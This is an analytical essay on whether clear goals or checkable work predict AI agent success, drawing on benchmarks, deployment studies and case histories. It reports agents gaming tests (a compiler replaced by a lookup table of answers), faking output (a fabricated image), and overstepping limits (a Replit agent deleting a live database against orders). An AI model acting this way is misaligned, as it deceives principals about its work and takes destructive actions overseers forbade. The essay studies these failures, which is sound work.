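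Developers have used the same approach outside benchmarks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how he translated Bun, a program he created for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, more than 30 times as many as gotree, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. As in MirrorCode, the old program defined the goal and was used to test the result. Because an engineer supervised the work, the project is better evidence of how much agents can do than of how much people will let them do unsupervised.

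### Looking for a pattern in METR's tasks

If clear goals or ways to check the work make tasks easier for agents, the effect should be visible across a large set of tasks. METR looked for something like this in its 2025 paper on time horizons, which scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including unclear scoring criteria, no way to verify the work, limited resources and mistakes the agent couldn't undo.

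Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would suggest, but they improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks. No task scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, while METR thought writing a good research paper would score at least 9. The score added together unclear goals, poor checks and irreversible mistakes, so it couldn't show which of them made models do worse.

In 2026 one researcher separated some of these properties, using METR's tasks and newer models. GPT-5.4 explored each task and graded it on about 25 properties, such as whether an agent could check its score with little effort, start again after a mistake, or succeed with methods it already knew. The researcher then compared these grades with how difficult each task was for AI, given its length. For example, if METR's curve predicted a 50% success rate for a model on a two-hour task and the model achieved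 70%, the task was 20 percentage points easier than expected. The researcher averaged the results of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, to measure difficulty.

Almost nothing predicted which tasks were easier. The researcher had chosen three combinations of properties in advance as the most promising. One was close to Greenblatt's category of software work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. All three effects were small, and one was in the opposite of the predicted direction. In the wider list, the only property that helped was whether the agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, and its effect was barely significant, on only one of three measures.

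This result is only weak evidence against the checking view. Nearly all of METR's tasks are software problems that a computer can grade, so even the "hard to check" ones are easier to check than a marketing plan or a prison sentence. Similarly, a study of professional basketball players might find that height hardly predicts who scores most, because short people rarely get into the sample. The grades were also mostly yes-or-no judgements by an AI model, which leave out a lot of detail. The researcher still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than at others.

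The result is even less informative about precise goals, because none of the properties measured how clear the instructions were. The closest property, whether an agent could tell that its work had reached the pass mark, is mainly about checking its work.

### Varying clarity and tests separately

A better experiment would vary the instructions and the tests independently. Researchers would give the same agent several hundred software jobs, each under four conditions, then mark all the results with a separate set of hidden tests. The success rates in this table are invented.

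| | Agent can check its work | Agent can't check its work |
|---|---|---|
| Clear instructions | 80% | 60% |
| Vague instructions | 50% | 20% |

In this example, clear instructions add 40 points when the agent has no check and 30 when it does. A check adds 30 points under vague instructions and 20 under clear ones. Each helps less when the agent already has the other, because a failed test can reveal a misunderstanding that a clear instruction could have prevented.

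The most important comparison is between the two middle cases, clear instructions without a check and vague instructions with one. If agents do better with clear instructions and no check, that supports the precise-goals view. The opposite result would support the checking view. With success rates near 50%, researchers would need about 400 independent attempts in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. This is feasible for coding agents, since SWE-bench Verified alone has 500 problems.

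The effects of clear instructions and of having a check are hard to separate, because adding visible tests also makes the instructions clearer. An agent that sees a test requiring dates in the form 31/12/2026, for example, learns which format the principal wants. Researchers could reduce this problem by telling the agent only whether its submission passed, but an agent with many attempts could still try date formats until one worked. An agent with clear instructions can also write its own tests, so the researchers might have to stop it from running code in the conditions without a check, which would make the work less realistic.

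Existing experiments resemble parts of this design. The study of Upwork jobs varied the instructions but not whether agents could run the tests. Another experiment, in which models turned scientific papers into code, varied the feedback. Even minimal feedback nearly doubled the pass rate, with models working from the same paper either way. This suggests that checking has a large effect of its own, but most failures came from misreading the paper or lacking knowledge of its field, and richer feedback can correct misreadings as well as bugs.

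*SpecBench* (2026) examines the most favourable condition, in which agents have a full specification and tests they can run. Its 30 tasks range from a small tool for reading data files to an operating system kernel. The tests visible to agents check each specified feature separately, while hidden tests combine the same features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and filtering one at a time, and a hidden test might use both at once.

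The best agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The specification covered everything in the hidden tests, so neither missing instructions nor a lack of tests can explain the gap. The agents had worked towards the visible tests, and the larger the program, the weaker the evidence those tests gave that the software met the specification.

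## Exact targets that missed what was wanted

A test is about the most exact goal a principal can give an agent, because a computer can decide whether the agent has met it. But a test is usually a *proxy*, a measurable target used in place of what the principal wants. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming task whose tests checked that one compressed file was smaller than another. If the file came out too large, one agent's code cut off the end until it was a byte smaller than the other file. The code passed the tests, but the shortened file was corrupt.

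An agent can meet an exact target and miss what was wanted without any motive to cheat. Both training and trial and error keep whatever raises the score. Anything the test omits survives only if it comes with something the test measures, or if the agent would have done it anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom's kitchen builder neglects care for much the same reason.

### A search that discarded the better program

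*SpecBench* measures the gap between meeting an exact target and doing what was wanted. Agents can use visible tests that check each feature separately, but they are graded on hidden (held-out) tests that combine features. The written specification states that people will use the features together. The gap is the share of visible tests that a program passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes.

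One task was to build a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. An agent first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines. Later in the same run, it compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and made a new "compiler" that just looked up the answers there.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
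|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| A database from another task | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

The search procedure that managed the agent kept the version with the best visible score. This exact target led it to replace a program that half worked with a useless lookup table.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. The database's failure was more typical. Its agent wrote separate pieces of code to join tables, group rows and filter the groups, and each piece passed its own test. When a single query needed all three, the grouping code couldn't find the columns that the joining code had added.

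The steep growth of the gap with program size describes the bad runs (the 90th percentile), and size predicted the gap only roughly. Flaws in the tests probably don't explain the whole gap. If each feature of an honestly written program works 95% of the time, and faults are independent, the program will pass only 77% of tests that combine five features (0.95⁵).

Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but raised it by 25 points on the compiler task and made little difference on several others. More complete tests seem to help when an agent could do the work but had no reason to, and seem to do little when the work is too hard for the agent.

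Human supervision doesn't necessarily make up for gaps in a test. The researchers also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under continuous human guidance, using a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In nearly all its failures, it accepted invalid code, such as a call that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The standard collection checked that valid programs ran correctly, but not that the compiler rejected invalid ones.

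Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that held-out tests did little to improve the detection of cheating on shorter programming problems, while an AI judge was very effective in clear-cut cases.

### Code that passed its tests and failed review

Agents working on SWE-bench Verified never see the tests that grade them, so they can't write code just to pass them. Code that passes can still be unacceptable. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

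Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a score of 100% meant AI changes were accepted as often as the human-written ones.

In METR's data, the share of tasks where models passed the tests was on average 34.9 points higher than the share where maintainers would have accepted their changes. Dividing the acceptance rate by 0.68 to correct it reduced the gap to 24.2 points. Even with the correction, maintainers would have turned down roughly half the changes that passed the tests.

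They gave three main kinds of reason:

- **Poor code quality:** the code was long-winded, for instance, or ignored the project's conventions.
- **Damage elsewhere:** the change fixed the reported problem but broke other code.
- **Failure to do the job:** the change didn't properly fix the problem, although the tests said it had.

Only the first case is mainly about unstated wishes. Users who report a bug don't usually describe the project's style, though a regular contributor would know it. In the third case, the agent had been told what was wrong, and the tests passed even though the agent hadn't fixed it.

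METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review. Each agent had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after getting comments. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, so models may be learning some of these unwritten standards. METR's earlier *Research Update*, from August 2025, covered only 18 tasks and found that none of the changes it reviewed were ready to merge.

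### Tests that demanded unstated details

Tests can also reject work that the principal would have been happy with. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher found faults in 27.4% of the tasks, and experienced engineers found them in 34.1%. Both groups looked closely only at the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had picked out, so they may have missed some faulty tasks.

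Some tests required one particular way of writing the code, and others checked for features that the prompt had left out. Some tests were so lenient that incomplete work passed. A few prompts misled agents. In one, the examples showed a single space at the start of a line, while the hidden test required two.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a clearer example of an omission, from the older benchmark. A user of pylint, a tool for checking Python code, reports that its diagrams don't reflect type hints, the notes programmers add to show what kind of data a variable holds. The user wants the diagram to show "a : String" when a type hint marks *a* as text.

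1. An agent writes a function that reads the hint and puts the right label in the diagram. Suppose it names the function "read_hint".
2. The hidden tests start by importing a function called "get_annotation". The original programmer chose that name, and the user's report never mentions it.
3. The import fails, so the tests can't run, and the agent fails a task that it has completed.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to measure how much unstated test requirements matter. They had an AI model loosen these requirements in the tests for SWE-bench Verified, then regraded 2,186 code changes that had failed. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Some of these may still have been wrong, since looser tests also let through bad work. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that seemed fair, 29% of failed changes passed.

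This suggests that METR's gap may be somewhat too large, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. However, METR checked this assumption on 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change.

Broken tests can lower scores, but models also pass some of them. The best models reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%, so these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests and lucky guesses probably explain some of these passes, and memory may explain others. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in the older benchmark that seemed almost impossible from their descriptions. In one, its reasoning referred to a setting that the prompt didn't require but the model remembered from a later version of the software.

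### Whether the goals were ever precise

A defender of the precise-goals view could say that none of these goals was fully precise, because the tests specified only part of what the principal wanted, and that a complete goal would have produced better work. This argument is reasonable for the pylint task, where nobody told the agent which name to use, and for maintainers' unwritten style rules.

As a general defence, though, it is circular. Whenever an agent fails, the defender can find something the instructions left out, so no result could count against the view.

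This explanation also doesn't fit some failures. Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 pieces of work that had passed the official tests and found that 34.4% broke a requirement of the prompt. For each violation, the audit produced a new test that the reference solution passed and the agent's work failed. The requirements were stated in the prompt or followed from it and the project's documentation, so the principal had supplied the information. SpecBench's specifications likewise covered everything in the held-out tests.

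It isn't always clear whether work broke a requirement or the requirement was vague. When Yao and colleagues reused tests from one agent's work to audit another's, their full audit confirmed only about half of the rejections. They mainly blame vague prompts for the disagreement. The share of passing work that broke a requirement ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, where only 28 pieces of work had passed. It was 43.5% on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark whose creators wrote its tests to avoid this problem.

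Another reading is that precision about part of a goal can do harm. The lookup table is good evidence for this, since the search discarded a better program for one that scored higher. The danger extends beyond writing software. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that models given clear objectives in security tests had disregarded signs that the systems they reached were real.

The evidence from METR and OpenAI is less direct because their agents couldn't see the tests. The tests therefore couldn't have distracted the agents during the task, although earlier training on similar tests might have taught them to neglect quality. These results mostly show that a measure of success can be exact and still be a poor one.

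Still, the second reading is more useful because an experiment could disprove it. Researchers could give agents the same complete specification with and without a partial set of tests. If partial precision does harm, agents with the tests should do worse on the parts the tests omit. SpecBench had no condition without visible tests, so it can't settle the question.

### Scoring clarity before the outcome

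To avoid the circular argument, forecasters need to score a goal's clarity before they know how the agent did. One way is to measure whether independent readers agree on which results meet the instructions:

1. Before any agent starts, someone collects about 20 possible results. Some are good, some are unfinished, some are wrong, and a few follow the wording while exploiting a gap in it.
2. Several readers who know the field but not the principal get the instructions and a factual description of each result. Working separately, they decide whether it meets the instructions.
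3. The principal separately marks the results that they would accept.

Agreement among the readers shows how exact the instructions are, and their agreement with the principal shows how fully the instructions cover what the principal wants. The ratings below are guesses about what such a trial would find.

| Instruction | Readers agree with each other | Readers agree with the principal |
|---|---|---|
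| "Take this trailer from the Dallas depot to the Houston depot by 6 pm" | Mostly | Mostly |
| "Close fifty support tickets a day" | Mostly | Often not |
| "Design a logo that feels like us" | Often not | Often not |

The support-ticket instruction is exact but incomplete. Its precision score would already be on record, so someone defending the idea that precise goals predict early success couldn't relabel the instruction to fit the result.

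Readers need a description of each result so that they don't have to check it themselves. Otherwise the measure would mix up how clear a goal is with how easy it is to verify. Checking a valley for landmines is slow and dangerous, but anyone told that two mines remain can say that the valley hasn't been cleared.

Agreement also has to be compared with chance. Evaluators for *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which gives agents real freelance projects, agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a reasonable client would accept the work. That sounds impressive, but agents failed almost every project at the time. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 5% of the work would agree 90.5% of the time. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, is

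**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

If two readers agree on 90% of results, κ is 0.8 when they would agree on 50% by chance, but slightly below zero when they would agree on 90.5% by chance. The 20 results should therefore include plenty that are good and plenty that aren't.

Even an agent with perfect instructions might not get a perfect score, because the people it works for can disagree with their colleagues or with their own earlier decisions. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. They rated most of the rejected changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches.

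Researchers have tried parts of this method. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three developers independently rated the clarity of each of 1,699 software tasks. In 38.3% of the tasks, at least one of them found a serious lack of detail. OpenAI later audited 138 of the tasks that passed this screening, chosen because one of its models often failed them, and found serious faults in 59.4%. These tasks were the most likely to be faulty, but the result shows that readers can approve a task without noticing what its test requires.

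Aggarwal and Hu came closer to scoring tasks in advance. They gave two AI models only the instructions and the tests, and asked whether every reasonable solution would pass. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified as having tests that were too strict. On average, the 30 best agent systems solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. The flagged tasks tended to be harder, but the gap was still more than 50 percentage points among tasks of similar difficulty.

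The two judges saw no agents' results, so a score based only on the task's text can predict which tasks agents will fail. The researchers developed the judges' instructions partly on tasks that nearly every agent had solved, which may have improved the predictions a little. The score measures the mismatch between the instructions and the test rather than how clear the instructions are, so a vague request with an equally undemanding test would still score well.

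The hardest part of the fuller measure may be thinking of the 20 results. If nobody includes a compiler that has merely memorised its answers, the readers and the principal may agree about all 20, and a badly incomplete goal will get a high score.

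## Early deployments and the cases where unclear goals were tolerated

Scoring a goal's clarity in advance would matter less if agents could make up for unclear goals themselves. On this view, a capable agent guesses most of what its principal means, asks about the rest and shows a draft before committing much time or money. A client who wants "a nicer home page" doesn't have to define "nicer" if the agent can make several versions in a few hours and learn from the one the client picks.

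In controlled tests, agents that could ask questions regained much of the performance they had lost to vague instructions. If they can do the same in ordinary use, people should be willing to delegate work they can only describe loosely.

### Agents that treat the goal as unknown

The theoretical version of this view is the *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. That reward depends on the state of the world (s), the person's action (a_H), the robot's action (a_R) and a parameter, θ, that describes what the person wants:

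**reward = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)**

Only the person knows the goal, θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches what the person does. Because the robot and the person share the same reward, the robot benefits from learning the goal and the person benefits from teaching it, even though nobody has told them to.

Suppose an AI travel agent thinks a new client is equally likely to want the fastest flight or the cheapest. The client deletes a cheap flight with two stops from the shortlist. If 80% of clients who want speed would do that, but only 20% of those who want a low price, the agent should now be 80% sure that this client wants speed:

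**(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8**

Whether the agent should now book the fast flight depends on what happens if that flight is the wrong one. Suppose the right ticket is worth $100 to the client, a wrong, nonrefundable ticket costs $200, and answering a question takes $5 of the client's time. If the airline allows cancellation for $4, the agent can correct a wrong booking and still deliver $96 of value.

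| The agent's choice | Expected value, no refunds | Expected value, $4 cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Book the fast flight now | $40 | $99 |
| Ask first | $95 | $95 |

The agent is equally unsure of the goal in both columns, but it should ask in the first and book in the second. Without refunds, it should book without asking only if it is more than 98% sure. So even in the theory most favorable to unclear goals, how much uncertainty an agent can accept depends on how serious a mistake would be.

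What the agent learns also depends on how the client generally behaves, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes as a distinctive feature of assistance games. If the client deletes flights at random to tidy the screen, the agent learns nothing from the deletion. A client who understands how the agent learns can help it by choosing more informative actions, such as marking the fastest flight as a favourite.

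The original model assumes that the person knows the goal and that it doesn't change. This doesn't fit the dentists who had to see the wrong calendar before they knew what they wanted. The model also assumes that the robot serves only one person. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study robots that serve several people with different preferences in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, and warn that these people may try to mislead the robot.

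For example, a dental practice might let an agent watch each dentist book appointments for a month before it takes over the schedule. A dentist who wants more emergency slots could keep extra ones free that month to exaggerate how much she values them. Fickinger and colleagues examine how far the losses from such exaggeration deter people from it. The dentist would lose income on every slot she left empty, but she might still do it if the loss were small.

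### What people let agents do

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) from agents that customers had built on the company's models. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and other fields each made up no more than a few percent.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. The study's estimate that 73% had a person in the loop is probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

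Sampling actions instead of jobs also exaggerates the share of work that takes many steps. If agents completed 100 coding jobs with 50 actions each and answered 1,000 customer emails with five actions each, coding would account for half the actions but only 9% of the jobs. The study therefore shows where agents take the most actions, which may not be where people delegate most often.

Other data give a different picture of what agents do. Anthropic cites a 2025 study of the AI search company Perplexity, in which productivity and learning tasks dominated. It also cites a survey by Pan and colleagues (2025), which found that the agents companies regularly used tended to be simple and supervised; 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. We can't tell from either study whether people delegated the clearer tasks first.

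In the February study, Anthropic rated agents' autonomy from 1 to 10, giving low scores to agents that appeared to be following explicit instructions. Small, well-defined tasks such as booking a restaurant scored 3 or 4, while sorting customer service requests scored above 6. These scores seem to contradict the precise-goals view, but the scale partly measured how vague the instructions were, so they can't show that people give more freedom to agents with vague goals.

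The study also recorded why Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped working and returned to the user. These were the most common reasons:

| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
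| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Vague requests caused only about one stop in eight, but this may understate how often unclear goals were an obstacle. A choice between approaches can also be a question about the goal, since a user choosing between a quick repair and a thorough one is deciding what result they want. The figures also leave out cases where the agent carried on without noticing that a request was vague. When people interrupted the agent, their most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent.

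Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from approving every step to watching the agent and correcting it when necessary. They were still supervising it, but in a way that makes loose instructions easier to accept. Half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds, so most users didn't have to wait long to fix a misunderstanding.

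### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined how people and agents divided the work in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the important decisions in each session and judged who had made them.

People made about 70% of the planning decisions (including what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. This fits the precise-goals view, since people mostly kept control of the goal and delegated the method. But Claude still made almost a third of the planning decisions. In sessions where it made more than 80% of them, it took about 16 actions per instruction, compared with an average of around ten, so people didn't check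 in more often when they left the plan to the agent.

The researchers also rated how much expertise each user showed in the task. The table compares sessions of similar value on similar work.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

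"Verified success" meant that the user appeared to have achieved their aim, with firm evidence such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. Some of the gap may come from this definition, because a novice who gets a working program may not think to test it.

The study doesn't show how much of the doubling in success rate comes from clear instructions, because expertise was rated on three signals: how precisely people framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce, then spots a case it gets wrong at the end of the month. The accountant has a clearer goal than a novice, and is also better at checking and correcting the result.

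The 77% is good evidence that vague instructions are often enough to get something useful. It is weaker evidence about autonomy, because the study excluded sessions in which a user gave Claude a single instruction and left, as well as sessions in which automated software ran Claude.

### Answers that people can ignore

Chat assistants are the most familiar case of people accepting unclear goals. Someone can type "make this email less awkward" without knowing what is wrong with it. If the new version is too formal, they can reject it in seconds and ask for another. The assistant doesn't send the email, so a misunderstanding usually wastes only a little time.

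Many of these requests are also better specified than they look. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues, found that about two thirds of writing requests asked the assistant to edit, criticise or translate text that the user had supplied. From that text, the assistant can get the subject, the facts and roughly how long the result should be. As with AI-made pictures, a person still decides what to do with each answer.

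Research agents work for longer without help. A user might ask for a report on the Portuguese wine market without saying whether they want to import wine, buy a vineyard or write an article. Google's Deep Research, released in December 2024, showed the user a plan to change or approve before it started searching. OpenAI's tool of the same name, released two months later, could ask clarifying questions and then work alone for up to half an hour. If the report still covers the wrong things, the user can skip those pages or run the agent again.

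Readers are less forgiving of false information. In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of the roughly A$440,000 it had charged for a report. An academic had found that the report cited publications that didn't exist, and Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model for some of the work. A clearer question wouldn't have prevented these errors, which became expensive because the report reached the client before anyone caught them.

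### Software from loose descriptions

In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for describing a program to an AI and accepting its code without reading it. He thought this was acceptable for throwaway weekend projects. A person making a quiz for a birthday party can start with a vague request like "something fun about Grandma", play the result, and then ask for bigger buttons or fewer questions on one topic.

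Software teams have used this process for decades to help clients discover what they want, but here each round takes minutes instead of weeks. The person doesn't need to understand the code because they can judge the quiz by playing it. If it turns out badly, they can delete it.

The method becomes riskier when the program contains something valuable. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. Although he had told the agent not to make any changes, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He later recovered the data.

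Lemkin gave the agent an exact order to change nothing, and the agent broke it. In response, Replit automatically separated development databases from live ones so that an agent could experiment without touching customers' records. This made a loosely described project safer by limiting the damage an agent could do.

### Klarna's customer service agent

Customer service is a better test of whether companies tolerate autonomy, because an agent can answer customers without anyone approving its replies. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff, and that customers resolved their problems in less than two minutes, down from 11.

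Some of Klarna's customer service work had clear goals, such as telling a customer when a payment was due, but the aim of treating customers well was much less clear. Klarna could tolerate that vagueness because most requests were routine and involved small sums, and a customer who got a useless answer could complain, try again or ask for a person. Klarna reported that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, so it had at least a rough way to tell whether the answers were working.

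Fifteen months later, in May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human. This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom would have predicted, because the assistant's savings were easier to measure than whether an upset customer felt listened to.

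Klarna still kept the assistant for routine work, but made it easier for people to take over the rest. In November 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, more than before the change.

Klarna's customer service assistant counts against the prediction that companies make their goals explicit before they let agents work unsupervised. Klarna probably had written policies on refunds and late payments from the start, but it seems to have worked out what good service required partly by seeing where the assistant fell short. It could learn this way because few of the mistakes were disastrous, whereas a hospital that worked out its prescribing standards this way would harm patients.

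### Recommendations with a substitute goal

Recommender systems were choosing what people saw long before language models could hold a conversation. YouTube wants to suggest videos that viewers will find worthwhile, but nobody can write down what makes a video worthwhile for two billion people. Its engineers replaced that aim with a series of proxies:

1. At first, the system favoured videos that people clicked on. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails.
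2. In 2012, YouTube switched its main target to the time people spent watching, since viewers tend to leave a video that doesn't deliver what its title promised.
3. Later, it asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict how others would answer.

Video recommenders are a large-scale example of tolerated autonomy, since no employee approves each suggestion. Viewers tolerate imperfect proxies for what they want because they choose from a list and can abandon a bad video within seconds. The company is also a principal, and its wishes are easier to measure than the viewers'. It has its own reason to accept watch time as a target because it earns money from advertising.

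The system had an exact target from the start, but only because the engineers had given up on specifying what viewers valued. If defenders of precise goals count this as a success, they must also count almost any vague job as precise once someone picks a number to maximise.

When stakes are low, harm can also build up slowly without being noticed. In a 2023 experiment on Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared posts chosen by its engagement-based algorithm with the most recent posts from accounts that people followed. The algorithm showed people more angry political posts and more hostility towards the other side, and users didn't prefer the political posts it picked. One irritating post does almost no damage, so hardly anyone has a reason to correct the system, even if thousands of such posts make people think worse of one another.

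### Freelance work that people have to judge

In most of these cases, either a person was there to reject bad work or the work was unimportant. The *Remote Labor Index* is a harder test because it uses substantial paid projects that a computer can't reliably grade. Its 240 projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. On average, they took human professionals 28.9 hours and cost $633.

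An agent gets the client's brief and files, and works without further help. Three evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that design work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The best agents have improved quickly. The 2025 result comes from the original paper, the July 2026 results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November results from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

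| Date | Agent or model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models are only part of the explanation. For the July tests, the researchers gave agents up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. They also added a second AI that reviewed the agents' work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety found that these reviews improved the results, so an agent can get some of the benefits of showing drafts without taking up the client's time.

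The index is a better test of hard-to-check work than of unclear goals, because the researchers made sure that every brief contained enough information to complete the project and left out work that required talking to the client. The early failures also came mostly from poor execution: agents usually pursued the right result but failed to deliver it. In the first round of tests, 46% of the agents' work was of poor quality, 36% was incomplete and 18% included corrupted files.

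Even so, the successes fit poorly with the precise-goals view. The few projects that agents completed well in 2025 were mainly creative, including logos, advertisements and sound effects for a retro video game. The Center for AI Safety listed transcribing music among the jobs that agents still could not do in July 2026, although writing down the notes in a recording is a much clearer goal than designing an attractive logo. However, evaluators only had to decide whether a reasonable client would accept a logo, and a real client with particular tastes might have been harder to please.

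Job length was no better at predicting success. Agents were about as likely to succeed on projects that had taken professionals a long time as on short ones, so a time horizon doesn't summarise their ability at this kind of work.

### How long unclear work stays protected

The rapid progress on freelance projects is also a problem for a strict version of verifier's law, because these projects are hard for a computer to check. The Center for AI Safety calibrated an AI judge on older models and used it to estimate that GPT-5.5 had completed 17.9% of projects, but human evaluators put the figure at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom. The fraud was obvious only to someone who opened the crude 3D model that the picture was supposed to show.

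But people could check the work fairly easily. Evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge projects that had taken an average of almost 29 hours to complete, about 150 times as long. They had a professional's version for comparison, which a real client wouldn't have. Still, a client who can recognise a bad floor plan in ten minutes can use an unreliable agent, even if no automatic test exists. Agents may also have learned some of the necessary skills, such as writing code and operating design software, on tasks that computers can grade.

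A rough extrapolation suggests that agents will soon be able to do most work of this kind. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025 and about 40% in November 2026. Its odds of success (successes per failure) doubled about every two and a half months, and at that rate the best agent would complete 90% of the projects by around September 2027. At half that rate, it would take until mid-2028. The estimate relies on a few results from set-ups that changed over time, and the remaining projects may be harder than the ones agents can already complete.

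Progress also varies between benchmarks where a judge grades the finished work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the model's gain on the freelance projects large and important, but notes that the cheaper Opus 5.5 still did better on two other benchmarks of this kind. So a model's rapid gain on one index doesn't necessarily carry over to other work that depends on judgement.

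Even when an agent can complete a project, it may not replace the person who does it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. A client may use agents for the parts they can describe and judge, and pay people to work out what the client needs.

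Work that depends on local knowledge may take longer to automate than work that is merely hard to grade. Epoch AI tested this on jobs that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Agents had to gather the context themselves, and Epoch AI held their work to the standards it expects of humans. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of these newer models, nor any of the four others she tested, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

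We can't tell from these scores how much of the shortfall came from missing context, because the tasks were also difficult in other ways. But where context is the main obstacle, an employer can give the agent access to old projects and past emails, and name a colleague to answer its questions, without waiting for a better model or writing a perfect specification.
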